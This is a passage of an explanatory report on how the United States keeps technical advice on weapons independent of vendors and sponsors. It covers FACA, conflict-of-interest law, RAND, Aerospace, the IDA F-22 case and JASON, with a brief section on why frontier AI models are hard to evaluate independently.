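# Keeping technical advice on military AI independent of the firms that sell it

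## Who advises governments on weapons, who pays, and what independence means

Governments buy most of their weapons from private companies, and they often want technical advice on them from people outside both the company and the purchasing office. Scientists, engineers and retired officers give this advice. They judge whether a missile can hit its target, whether a test proved what the maker reported, or whether a new technology is worth funding. In the United States, the practice took its present form after the Second World War, when the government wanted to keep access to the scientists who had built radar and the atomic bomb. It now extends to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build and armed forces have begun to use.

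Two parties have an interest in what the advisers conclude. The vendor sells the system or hopes to, and the sponsor is the government agency that commissions and pays for the advice. Advice is independent to the extent that neither can steer it, and that depends mostly on administrative details such as contracts and appointment letters.

### Why a buyer needs outside judgment

An army can drive a truck before buying it, but it cannot try a missile interceptor against a real attack, and it may own interceptors for thirty years without learning how well they work. Meanwhile, it relies on test results, and the vendor usually designed the system, ran the early tests and employs the people who understand them best.

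Contracts can fix some of this. A fixed price or a warranty makes the vendor bear part of the financial cost of failure, but companies are wary of such terms for technology that nobody has built before, and a refund does little for a crew whose interceptor missed. Rival vendors will readily point out a competitor's flaws, and their criticism may be good, but they also have products to sell.

The government employs able engineers too, but the office that manages a weapons program usually depends on that program for its budget. An officer who recommends ending it is therefore arguing against the office's interests and perhaps hurting their own chances of promotion. In a new field, the government may lack people with the necessary expertise.

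### The two dependencies

An adviser can depend on the vendor through obvious ties such as shares, a salary, consulting fees, or the hope of a job once the study is over. Access to data is a less visible tie. If only the vendor has the test records, the adviser sees what the vendor hands over and has a reason to stay on good terms while asking for more. These ties can influence an adviser who is acting in good faith. An engineer who spent twenty years designing guidance systems has learned to see problems the way designers do, but is also the person most likely to find a fault in such a system. Excluding everyone with a tie to industry would also exclude much of the knowledge.

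Dependence on the sponsor works through other channels. The sponsor funds the work and can withdraw the money, and it may appoint and replace the members. It chooses the question, which can settle much of the answer. A panel asked to find the best design for a system, for example, is not asked whether the system should be built. The sponsor may also decide whether anyone else reads the report, through a contract clause or by classifying the text. Sometimes the control is open. Seck (2026), in *Hegseth to chair Pentagon's new Homeland Defense advisory board*, reported that the defense secretary would chair a board that advises his own department.

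Congress addressed both pressures in the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, the main US law on outside advisers. Any bill that creates an advisory committee must include provisions to keep the committee's advice from being "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest" (*Federal Advisory Committee Act*, 2013 copy published by the General Services Administration, which oversees such committees). In practice, the detailed federal rules restrict the vendor's influence much more than the sponsor's.

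### Five forms of adviser

American weapons advice has come mainly from five kinds of body.

A federal advisory committee is a group with outside members that advises the President or an agency under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). Members serve part-time, many as volunteers, and the sponsor normally supplies staff and meeting rooms. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), counts 1,021 such committees across the government in fiscal year 2023.

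Universities, nonprofits and companies run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) under long-term government contracts. The centers have full-time staff, who can work on one problem for years. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, has a section on *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* that gives them more access to government and supplier data, including companies' proprietary data, than ordinary contractors get. In return, a center must work with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. The government also does not intend centers to use their special access to compete with private firms.

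That bargain separates the center from the vendors but leaves it close to the agency. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) had the head of the sponsoring agency decide whether to continue or end a center, based on a review that included how well the center had kept its independence. So the agency, which is the party best able to threaten that independence, also assesses it. The rewritten *FAR Part 35* (2025) puts the FFRDC rules in their own subpart, with separate articles on review and termination.

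A contractor-run group of academics is a looser arrangement. Professors keep their university posts and advise the government for a few weeks a year, while a single organization holds the contract and handles pay and administration. The best-known example is JASON, a group of scientists that began work in 1960. The members are not on the government's payroll, and such a group may choose its own members, which a federal advisory committee normally cannot do.

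An official test office is part of the government but separate from the offices that manage weapons programs. The Pentagon's is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983. It oversees operational testing, which is separate from the developer's own tests and has a system's intended users try it under realistic conditions. Its permanent staff are government employees, so vendors have less influence over them. Their protection from the Pentagon's leadership comes largely from statute.

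Last, an outside society or nonprofit can use its own money or a foundation's to study a weapon that no agency asked it to study. The American Physical Society, the professional body of American physicists, has done this. Such a group picks its own question and publishes what it likes, but it may never see the classified data, and officials are free to ignore it.

### What the advisory committee law requires

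By 1970 a House committee had concluded that advisory committees had multiplied without any common policy. Two years later, the Senate report on the bill that became the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) warned that, without public scrutiny, private interests could influence federal decisions through these committees. FACA mostly imposed procedural requirements, which Stuessy and Marchsteiner describe in detail.

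The agency first files a charter that defines the committee's mission and duties. It sends copies to the agency head, the congressional committees with jurisdiction, the General Services Administration and the Library of Congress. The committee cannot meet without a charter, which lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. An agency that sets up a committee on its own authority must also explain why no existing body could do the work.

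The law requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions the committee performs. An agency that creates a committee on its own initiative must also file a plan for achieving that balance. But the Act prescribes no nomination procedure, and the agency head makes the final choice of members unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, so the sponsoring agency largely determines what balance means in practice.

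The agency must announce each meeting in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, at least 15 days ahead. Meetings are open to the public, and anyone may file a written statement. A government employee, the designated federal officer, calls the meeting, approves the agenda, must attend, and may adjourn it. The committee must keep detailed minutes, and the public can inspect its records. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that some committees had broken the rule on minutes. The committees' advice is not binding, and the President must tell Congress what action will follow, or why none will, only when the report comes from a presidential committee.

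An agency head can close all or part of an advisory committee's meeting by stating the reasons in writing, on any of ten grounds in the Government in the Sunshine Act, an open-meetings law. These include classified defense information and trade secrets. A committee on weapons will constantly deal with both, so its sponsor can cite either its own secrets or the vendor's to close a meeting. Committees of the Central Intelligence Agency are exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA).

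There are other ways around the open-meeting rules. A subcommittee is exempt if it reports to its parent committee and not directly to an official. So are gatherings to do research or draft papers before a full meeting, and groups whose members give individual advice. The Act covers a group that the government did not establish only if the government "utilizes" it, which under the regulations means actual management or control. How that test applies to a group run by a contractor matters in the suit over Project Meridian, a Pentagon war study. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) reported on the study in September, and *Project Meridian lawsuit* (The Dispute Index, 2026) tracks the suit.

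Courts do enforce FACA, but slowly. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group, which wrote its report out of public view. On January 30, 2026, federal judge William Young held that the group had failed to meet FACA's requirements (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*, 2026). He rejected the administration's argument that the group was exempt (Bloomberg Government, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026). By then the report had been public for about six months.

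Other suits never get that far. Bower's (2025) *Advocacy Groups File Four Lawsuits Against Musk-Led DOGE* describes three suits, filed within minutes of the January 2025 inauguration, that asked judges to halt Elon Musk's cost-cutting group until it complied with FACA. Plaintiffs later abandoned two of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Union, Groups Drop DOGE Lawsuit Based on Federal Advisory Law*.

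### Ethics rules for the individual adviser

FACA governs the group. The agency's classification of a member determines what that member may do about a company they have a stake in.

Most outside experts whom an agency wants for their own judgment become special government employees. They work no more than 130 days in any 365 and file financial disclosure reports, which the public generally cannot see. A committee member may instead represent an interest, such as an industry or a labor union. Representatives are not government employees, and the agency expects them to be partial and does not review them for conflicts of interest. A vendor's executive could therefore sit on a committee without any ethics review if the agency appointed that person to speak for the industry.

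The central rule for special government employees is a criminal statute, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), which dates from 1962. It forbids employees to take part "personally and substantially", including by giving advice, in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner, employer or prospective employer count as the employee's own. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

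An adviser with such an interest has two main ways to stay within the law. One is recusal, stepping aside from the matter. The other is a waiver, official permission to take part anyway, and section 208 provides two kinds:

- Any employee may disclose the interest in full and obtain, in advance, a written finding that it is too small to be likely to affect the employee's integrity.
- For a special government employee on a FACA committee, the official may certify instead that the need for that person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Congress added this option in 1989.

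The standard for committee members is much easier to meet, because even a large interest can be waived if the member's expertise is scarce enough. The official responsible for the appointment decides in both cases, so a sponsor that badly wants a particular adviser can waive that adviser's tie to the vendor. The public may request a copy of the waiver, but the agency can withhold parts of it.

How far the ban reaches depends on the words "particular matter". Suppose an engineer employed by a missile maker sits on a Pentagon committee. If the committee discusses a contract for which that company is bidding, the engineer must step aside or get a waiver. If it discusses a testing rule for all missile makers, a standing exemption lets the engineer take part despite the interest that comes with the job, as long as the rule has no special effect on the employer beyond its effect on the whole class.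 The Department of Health and Human Services describes this exemption in its guidance for outside advisers. Owning shares in the employer would still disqualify the engineer. If the committee debates whether the country should spend more on missiles and less on ships, the subject is usually too broad to be a particular matter, so section 208 does not apply, even though advice at that level can be worth more to the employer than any single contract.

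Section 208 covers government officers and employees, but not FFRDC staff or professors who advise through a contractor. The limits on those advisers come mainly from contract terms on organizational conflicts of interest.

### Five questions to put to any adviser

Legal form gives only a rough idea of how independent an adviser is. These questions get closer:

1. Who pays, and for how long? A body with a single customer and a yearly budget has more to fear from an unwelcome finding than one with several customers or a long contract.
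2. Who picks the members? It may be the sponsor, Congress, the contractor, or the existing members.
3. Who picks the questions? What matters most is whether the body can begin a study that nobody in the agency wants.
4. Who may publish? FACA does not oblige a committee to write a report at all. If it does write one, a copy must go to the Library of Congress for the public to read, but classification can keep the text from view.
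5. Who can close the body?

An adviser who knows that the agency can close the whole body may soften a report without being asked. The executive branch can close committees that agencies create themselves. President Clinton ordered agencies to abolish a third of them in 1993, and President Trump gave a similar order in 2019. In Trump's second term the government has terminated more than 100 science-focused committees, according to a count by the journal *Nature* cited in NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026). One of them, on long COVID, had never met. The White House called the dissolved committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

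A committee that Congress created by statute is safer because no executive order can end it. But Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that such a committee cannot do business without an approved charter, so an administration may still be able to halt its work.

### Why frontier AI makes this harder

A government can limit a missile vendor's advantage by buying a missile, firing it on its own range and measuring the results with its own instruments. But a company that sells a frontier model often keeps the model itself. Users send requests to a model running on computers that the company or a cloud provider controls, while the company holds the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behavior), its training records and most of the results of its own tests. The company can also change the model after an outside test ends, and it often decides how much outside evaluators can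 see.

Many of the people who best understand how general-purpose AI models fail work for the companies that build them, often with pay in shares, the kind of interest that section 208 treats most strictly. Independent experts may have worked for these companies or hope to. Because the models have many uses, test results from one use, such as summarizing maintenance records, are little help to a commander in judging another, such as picking out targets. To judge a military use, an evaluator needs the model from the vendor and realistic, probably classified, missions from the sponsor, and either can stop the work by withholding its part.

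## RAND, Aerospace and IDA: moving advisers out of the companies that build weapons

In 1946 the Army Air Forces, which became the Air Force, created Project RAND (from "research and development"), its first standing group of outside analysts. The group worked inside Douglas Aircraft, a major builder of military planes, under a contract with the company. According to RAND's *Our History*, the purpose was to keep the civilian expertise that had just helped win the war. The project's first assignment was to design a satellite, or "world-circling spaceship", in three weeks.

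Using a company had practical advantages. The Air Force later said it used outside organizations because it had no time to build such expertise itself and civil service rules made it hard to hire the right people quickly. *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, records this explanation.

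### RAND leaves Douglas

The contract put all the parties in an awkward position, even if no analyst ever biased a result. RAND's analysts advised the Air Force on which kinds of aircraft and missile were worth developing, and Douglas hoped to build them. To compare designs properly, the analysts needed data from Douglas's competitors, who had good reason not to send it to people on Douglas's payroll. Air Force officers had to expect losing bidders to blame RAND whenever Douglas won a contract. Douglas could lose work too, because the easiest way for an officer to avoid that complaint was to choose another company.

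The Air Force's chief of staff approved separating Project RAND from Douglas Aircraft in February 1948. On November 1 the contract passed from Douglas to the RAND Corporation, a new nonprofit with a board of private citizens.

As a new nonprofit, RAND needed cash to pay salaries while it waited for government payments. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a second loan from a private bank. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* puts the two loans together at $1 million, while the same group's entry *RAND Corporation* gives that figure for the Ford loan alone. Ford enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify its research. The Air Force was still RAND's main customer, but RAND's researchers no longer worked for a manufacturer.

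### A missile director that could not build missiles

RAND wrote studies, which the Air Force could ignore. Ramo-Wooldridge had more power, because it directed other companies' engineers.

Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge founded Ramo-Wooldridge in September 1953, after disagreements with their employer, Howard Hughes. Thompson Products, a manufacturer, provided the money. According to Astronautics Now, the firm began with four employees, including the founders, in a former barbershop near the Los Angeles airport. In February 1954 an expert committee gave the Air Force recommendations on long-range missiles. The Air Force wanted to move fast and judged that neither its own staff nor industry had the competence to manage the work. Ramo-Wooldridge gathered scientists and engineers from universities, companies and laboratories, and took over the systems engineering and technical direction of the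 Atlas missile, then of the Titan and the Thor.

Those two terms describe a specific job. The Air Force divided each missile into large parts and gave each part to a different "associate contractor". Someone had to write the specifications, decide how the parts would fit together, supervise the tests, and tell one company to change its design when another company's design changed. A company doing this job could write specifications that favored its own products, and it could see every contractor's work. The Air Force therefore barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the missiles it directed.

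The ban removed the most direct conflict of interest, but Ramo-Wooldridge was still a business with investors, and other contractors worried that it would profit elsewhere from what it learned about them and about the government's plans. In 1958 it merged with Thompson Products to form Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, later TRW, so the company providing technical direction for the missile program was now part of a manufacturer. The House Committee on Government Operations examined the arrangement in a 1959 report, and pressure grew to turn TRW's missile subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, into a nonprofit.

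The Air Force moved only part of the subsidiary's work to a nonprofit. The nonprofit Aerospace Corporation opened in June 1960 with nearly half of the subsidiary's employees, according to *TRW Inc*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Aerospace led the conversion of the Atlas and Titan missiles into launchers for the Mercury and Gemini astronauts. TRW kept the intercontinental missile work and was still barred from selling hardware for it after 1965.

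### Working between rival firms

Even as a nonprofit, Aerospace had to win the contractors' trust. The most detailed account of how it tried is *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer* by Jensen, who was then the corporation's general counsel and had earlier been a lawyer at Douglas.

Aerospace had no contract with the companies it was supposed to direct, so they had no contractual obligation to follow its direction. The Air Force solved this by writing an "enabling clause" into each associate contractor's contract, which required the contractor to attend meetings, supply technical information and accept technical direction from Aerospace. When a direction would change the contract, the Air Force and Aerospace issued it jointly as a numbered written order, because only a government official could commit the government to pay more.

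Trade secrets were harder to handle because Aerospace needed companies' private data to judge their designs. A company would normally hide such data from competitors, and possibly from the government too, for fear that officials would use it to invite cheaper bids. Aerospace promised to protect the data as carefully as a prudent company protects its own, but warned that it would give the data to the government if required. A company that was still uneasy could negotiate a special contract for particular data.

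Jensen argued that a nonprofit "poses no threat to industry" because it cannot distribute its earnings and risks its tax exemption if it goes into business. He was an advocate, but the safeguard was real, since Aerospace had no shareholders who could gain from a competitor's secret. Nonprofit status did much less to control the private interests of its staff. Jensen pointed out that a private employer lacks the criminal penalties that Congress had provided for government employees, and that its civil remedies mostly come after the damage is done. Aerospace relied on periodic disclosure by employees in sensitive positions and on terms in their employment contracts. The Institute for Defense Analyses later depended on much the same methods.

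### The Bell Report and the rules that followed

By 1962 the Pentagon had created several more such corporations, including MITRE, which was formed in 1958 to work on electronic command systems and much later managed the contract for the JASON scientists. The federal government was spending $10.3 billion a year on research and development, about 80 percent of it through outside organizations, but nobody had written general rules for the ones that advised it.

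A committee under the budget director, David Bell, tried to set principles for research contracting. President Kennedy sent its findings, known as the Bell Report, to Congress on April 30, 1962. The committee wanted the government to choose research contractors who would do the job well and to avoid assignments with a built-in conflict of interest. It also wanted the government to keep certain management decisions for itself, which requires competent officials. In the accompanying letter, Kennedy (1962) pressed Congress to reform federal pay that session.

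The Pentagon turned the second consideration into rules in June 1963, in a directive whose text survives in the CIA's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (1963). Contracting officers were to ask whether a contractor's position might bias its judgment or give it an unfair competitive advantage. Either was enough to require action. The main prohibitions were these:

- A company that does systems engineering and technical direction for a system, without overall responsibility for developing, assembling or producing it, may not later supply that system or its major components.
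- A company that writes complete specifications for an existing type of product may not sell the product for a reasonable period, which includes at least the first purchase.
- A company that helps write the statement of work for a competition may not win that competition, unless it is the only possible source or helped to develop the system.

The directive's examples show how narrow its first prohibition is. A company that directs work on a submarine's power plant cannot sell parts for the power plant, but it can sell navigation equipment for the same submarine. If the Navy cancels a system and later starts a fundamentally different one for the same purpose, the company that was technical director of the first may bid on the second.

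The exemption for developers matters more. A company that designs a new electronic device may write the specifications for it and then sell it. The drafters acknowledged that this gives the company an advantage, but called the advantage unavoidable and therefore not unfair, because the Pentagon wanted the most advanced firms to do the development. The rules thus kept hired advisers from becoming vendors but let vendors shape the requirements for their own inventions, where a buyer of new technology most needs independent advice.

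The current rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and the Pentagon's supplement to it, the DFARS, and much of the numbering is new. The 2025 rewrite moved the rules on federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), the legal form that RAND's defense centers, Aerospace and IDA now take, from section 35.017 to subpart 35.4. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* has required Pentagon contracting officers to use the new text since February 1, 2026. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, issued the rewritten parts as temporary "class deviations" and is now putting them through formal rulemaking.

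| Subject | Current number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational conflicts of interest, all contractors | FAR subpart 9.5 | Descends from the 1963 rules on bias and unfair advantage |
| Independence of an FFRDC | FAR 35.402(c) | Must be objective, independent and free of organizational conflicts |
| Competing with industry | FAR 35.402(d) and 35.403(b)(4) | May not use its special access to compete, or bid against other firms for federal contracts except to run an FFRDC |
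| Length of the agreement | FAR 35.403(d) | Five years at most, renewable after review |
| Trustees who sit on contractors' boards | DFARS 235.402(b) | No Pentagon money for the center unless the Pentagon has approved its conflict policy |
| Companies that manage whole weapons programs | DFARS 209.570 | Limits contracts with "lead system integrators" |

A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) would move the provisions on organizational conflicts of interest from subpart 9.5 to a new subpart, 3.12, to carry out a law on such conflicts. When officials rewrote Part 3 that September, they left the proposal for a separate rulemaking, according to the law firm Schwabe's summary, *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*. Major weapons programs have stricter provisions under a 2009 reform act. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*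 (2013) placed those provisions at 209.571.

Under the current rules, centers "must not" use their access to compete with private firms, which the old text described as "not the Government's intent". An industrial company may still run a center if the center is autonomous or an identifiable separate unit, so an arrangement like Project RAND's at Douglas would in principle still be lawful, with the analysts more strictly separated from the rest of the company. The ban on competing does not apply to the parent organization or its other subsidiaries, as long as they compete outside the center.

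### IDA and the F-22

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) dates from 1956, when the Pentagon wanted a nonprofit to analyze strategy for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's research chief. IDA makes no weapons and has no shareholders, but in 2006 its president had a personal stake in a fighter aircraft that IDA was studying.

Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, joined IDA in October 2002 and became president in November 2003. He also sat on the boards of EDO, which made the missile launchers inside the F-22's weapons bays, and, from March 2003, of Tyco, a conglomerate that sold small electronic parts for the plane. He listed both posts on his yearly disclosure forms. The trustees who chose him as president had discussed EDO with him and agreed that he would step aside from any study that concerned it.

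IDA produced two F-22 studies during those years. Congress required an independent estimate of the aircraft's cost, which IDA began in September 2004 and delivered in August 2005. In January 2006, the Pentagon asked IDA whether a single three-year contract for 60 aircraft would be cheaper than three yearly purchases. IDA reported in May that the single contract would save about $225 million, or roughly 2.5 percent.

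On July 25, 2006, the *Washington Post* reported Blair's ties to EDO. The Senate Armed Services Committee's airland subcommittee held a hearing on the F-22 the same day, and the committee's chairman, John Warner, called the matter "extremely, extremely disturbing" (Government Executive, *Senator concerned contracting report may have been tainted*, 2006). Warner, Carl Levin and John McCain asked for an investigation. Blair left EDO's board at the end of July, donated his shares to charity and gave up his options. He resigned from IDA in September.

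The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006), issued on November 30, found that Blair had broken IDA's conflict-of-interest rules by not disqualifying himself from all IDA work related to the F-22. It also found that the violation had no effect on either study.

On the cost estimate, Blair had joined a senior review group that met three times. He told the investigators he had thought this acceptable because the estimate was a fairly mechanical exercise, EDO's part of the aircraft was small, and as president he was responsible for the quality of a study that Congress had asked for. He decided this without consulting anyone at IDA. Yet in December 2005 he disqualified himself from a study of equipment for jamming roadside bombs, which EDO and a Tyco subsidiary both made. On the three-year contract, he signed the order that started the work, received progress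 reports every two weeks and read the finished study.

There is fairly good evidence that none of this affected the studies. Six analysts who had worked on both testified that Blair gave no direction, and one of the few things they remembered him doing was giving a "booster-ish" speech at the opening meeting. They also testified that the savings in the final report matched their working papers. EDO's launchers made up less than half of 1 percent of the F-22's cost and brought in less than 3 percent of EDO's sales. EDO's share price did not jump when IDA finished the study. But the analysts had worked for Blair, and the investigators did not report redoing the savings calculation themselves. Blair had also told the *Post* that he was heavily involved in the report on the three-year contract. He later testified that he had confused the two studies and misremembered his part in the earlier one.

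His direct financial interest was modest. The inspector general's published report blacks out the size of his holdings, but *Preying On The Taxpayer*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, lists 1,787 shares and 30,000 stock options. At that summer's prices the shares were worth perhaps $40,000 to $46,000, though the options could have become worth much more.

Enforcement failed. IDA had written rules, the staff knew them, and the president had declared his interests every year. But the rules let the person with the conflict decide whether to step aside, and nobody checked the president's outside posts against IDA's list of studies. The inspector general judged IDA's oversight too weak to catch or correct the breach. The law on trustees who sit on contractors' boards, which had applied to Pentagon money since fiscal year 1992, did not help either. It lets a center keep such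 trustees if the Pentagon has approved its conflict policy, and IDA's general counsel testified that the Pentagon had approved IDA's policy.

*No More Conflicts for Admiral Blair*, by the watchdog group POGO, argued for applying federal conflict-of-interest law to these centers, since the government pays for them entirely. That would have changed the consequences of breaking the rule more than the rule itself, because IDA already required employees to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. The criminal statute is narrower, and a prosecutor would have had to show that sitting through review meetings counted as taking part "personally and substantially". But Blair would have needed a written waiver from an official to take part lawfully, and could not have decided for himself that he was exempt.

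The dates in the inspector general's report suggest another kind of pressure. The Pentagon formally chose the three-year contract on December 20, 2005, and the choice went into the President's budget. The Pentagon asked IDA for the study five weeks later. The law allowed such a contract only if it met six conditions. The first was substantial savings, and the Air Force relied entirely on IDA for that one. The Air Force sent its justification to Congress on May 16, one day after IDA finished. Normally the Air Force would have done the comparison itself, but time was short and IDA had fresh data from its earlier work.

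The analysts testified that nobody had influenced the report, and the savings may well have been real, but a finding of no savings would have contradicted a decision already in the budget. IDA's reputation for independence was also useful to Lockheed Martin, the F-22's maker. By POGO's account, the company's lobbyists promoted the finding in the hours before the Senate debate and told Senate offices that IDA had found that the plane met all the conditions. POGO thought the lobbyists had misread the study. The Pentagon would still have chosen the question, the deadline and the adviser if Blair had never met anyone from EDO.

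### One main customer

Advisers who left the manufacturers came to rely on the government for nearly all their income. The Bell committee noticed this in 1962, when it asked whether a corporation that the government had created and entirely funded was really public or private. In 1969 GAO defined a nonprofit as "sponsored" if an agency had taken responsibility for providing enough work and revenue to keep it going.

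Centers depend on their sponsors partly because of rules that protect vendors. A center may not bid against companies for ordinary federal contracts, so it cannot easily replace a sponsor it has offended. Under *FAR Part 35*, the sponsoring agreement determines whether the center may work for anyone else, and the center may serve other agencies only when private firms do not offer the service. The regulation encourages long relationships because they attract good staff and help a center stay objective. This reasoning has some merit, but the sponsor still decides at least every five years whether to continue the relationship.

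In the 1960s the argument over this dependence was mostly about "fees", the payments a nonprofit received on top of its costs. A center's managers could spend the fee as they chose, including on work the sponsor had not ordered. The Bell committee supported fees to carry an organization through gaps between contracts and to pay for research of its own choosing, without which it would struggle to keep good scientists. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, went further and called the fee the only proven way to give such centers a desirable measure of independence.

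GAO surveyed how 12 sponsored organizations used their fees, which totaled about $9 million a year. Many spent little of the money on independent research, and some paid for such research mainly by charging it to their contracts. Some were saving the money to find other clients in case their sponsors no longer needed them, and GAO questioned whether the government should pay for that. It wanted fees limited to a small reserve and necessary business expenses, with any independent research charged to contracts. Several organizations did not comment directly on the proposal, but most that did objected that it would make them less useful to the government and take away the money that supported their independence. GAO answered that other organizations already performed their sponsors' missions satisfactorily on little or no fee. That is weak evidence of independence, because it shows only that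 the sponsors were satisfied. The savings GAO questioned would have let an organization survive a dispute with its sponsor.

From 1961, Air Force policy was to set each corporation's fee according to its needs. In 1966 the Secretary of the Air Force complained that this had failed to lower fees and had left the Air Force, rather than each corporation's trustees, deciding how to divide the money. The Pentagon then switched to a formula that reduced the fee for sponsored nonprofits because they already had a sponsor's continuing support.

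Private money can partly solve this problem. Ford's 1952 loan helped RAND broaden its research, and private donors now pay for some of RAND's work on AI, though they have interests of their own. The Bell committee also suggested a government "institute" that would answer to a Cabinet officer but have its own board of regents and considerable freedom in its internal affairs. GAO found in 1969 that no agency had acted on the idea.

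## JASON: academic scientists who chose their own members

In its early years IDA also housed the academics who became JASON. Late in 1959 several physicists doing nuclear-rocket research at Los Alamos were planning to start a company. Charles Townes, a physicist then working for IDA, appealed to their patriotism and persuaded them to set up inside IDA instead. Herbert York, who ran research at the Pentagon, knew many of them and approved $250,000 at once, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022). The founders listed the people they most wanted to work with and invited them to Washington. About 80 percent joined, all of them physicists and friends of the founders, and seven later won Nobel Prizes.

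The group began work in January 1960 with around 20 members. Mildred Goldberger, who was married to one of the founders, named it JASON after the hero of the Greek myth, so the capital letters don't stand for anything.

### How the group works

JASON still recruits in much the same way. No outside body appoints its managers. They invite new members, and the agencies that pay for the work have no vote. In 2002 a candidate needed a strong research record and a tenured post at a research university, and had to be willing to give up much of every summer, as Puzzanghera reported in *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (2002). Members also need security clearances. They can stay as long as they like unless the managers ask them to leave, though they become less active "senior advisers" at 65. The science writer Ann Finkbeiner, who has written a history of the group, put its size at 30 to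 40 in *JASON past, present, and future* (2011). HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a Pentagon contracting notice from May 2026, puts it at about 70.

A study starts with a question from an agency. JASON negotiates the wording to get a specific question that physics or mathematics can answer, and it turns down policy questions and social science. Members can suggest topics, but some agency has to pay. A spring meeting in Washington sets the agenda. The members then spend about six weeks in La Jolla, near San Diego, where officials and outside experts brief them and they work through the problem together, often arguing at length. Steven Koonin, the physicist who chaired the group in 2002, told Puzzanghera, "We still write reports that have equations in them." JASON then produced 20 to 30 studies a year. Finkbeiner estimated in 2011 that half to three-quarters were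 classified.

The money passes through a host contractor, which pays the members by the day, books their travel, manages their clearances and provides rooms where they can discuss classified information. IDA was the first host. SRI, a research institute in California, took over in the early 1970s, and MITRE has been the host for more than twenty years. Because a contractor runs the group, JASON has operated outside FACA.

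In 2004 JASON members earned $850 a day, or about $25,000 for six five-day weeks. Finkbeiner thought they could make ten times more by consulting for industry. A member who displeases a sponsor therefore risks little, since the university still pays their salary and the summer fee is modest by their standards. The group as a whole is less secure because it has no endowment. Gerald Joyce, who became its head in 2011, described its budget as the sum of the studies it is doing.

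### Answers that sponsors and laboratories disliked

Some officials go to JASON because other advisers will not reject a project. In a typical case, one sponsor told Finkbeiner, an agency director asks the agency's own science board about a technology that does not work, and the board recommends more research because it does not want to kill the project. JASON, the sponsor said, would explain why the technology cannot work. The Pentagon's research office ended an Army program on JASON's advice. The program was for a rail gun, which fires projectiles along metal rails with electric current. JASON found that the gun could outshoot conventional artillery but that nobody could make it small enough for a tank.

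In that case the official who asked the question was free to accept the answer. Nuclear weapons are a harder test because the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, and its three weapons laboratories depend on the programs that JASON judges.

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992 and has since had to judge its aging warheads by other means. In 1995 JASON concluded that this was possible, and President Clinton soon backed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. In 2007 JASON reviewed the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the Bush administration wanted. Finkbeiner credits JASON with helping to end the project.

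Two years later a House subcommittee asked JASON to compare replacement with the existing "life extension" programs, in which engineers swap old parts for nearly identical new ones. JASON found "no evidence" that aging and life extension had made it riskier to certify the warheads, and wrote that the warheads could last decades more. Collina noted in *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades* that Defense Secretary Robert Gates had said two months earlier that the country would "probably" need one or two new designs.

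The laboratories objected in letters from their directors, which Michael Turner, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had requested and published in March 2010. The director of Livermore, quoted in Lugo's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary*, thought the public summary understated the risks when read without the classified report. The director of Los Alamos agreed with the findings in general but thought people had misread some of them. The most specific complaint was in *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options* (Hunter, 2010). Hunter, who directed Sandia, the laboratory responsible for a warhead's non-nuclear parts, pointed out that JASON had studied only the nuclear explosive package but had worded its findings as if they covered the whole warhead. Electronics and other components also age, and Hunter did not believe the stockpile could last for decades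 unless modern parts replaced them.

That is a fair technical point, and JASON's summary would have been better with the qualification. The point also came from the laboratory that would design the new parts. The directors' position was milder than their letters might suggest at first reading. Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* observes that none of them argued that confidence in the stockpile required new warhead designs or a return to testing. They welcomed JASON's warning that the program for inspecting old warheads was becoming inadequate, which supported their case for more money. Outsiders could not judge the main disagreement, because both sides were describing a classified report.

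### Three reports on old plutonium

JASON's reports on plutonium show how the same group, studying much the same problem, could both help and embarrass a sponsor. A "pit" is the plutonium core of a warhead's first stage. Plutonium decays radioactively, and the decay slowly damages the metal. A weapon's margin is how far its expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs to work. The laboratories compare that margin with the uncertainty in their estimates, and a pit reaches the end of its life when aging has reduced the margin too much. The age at which this happens differs between warhead types.

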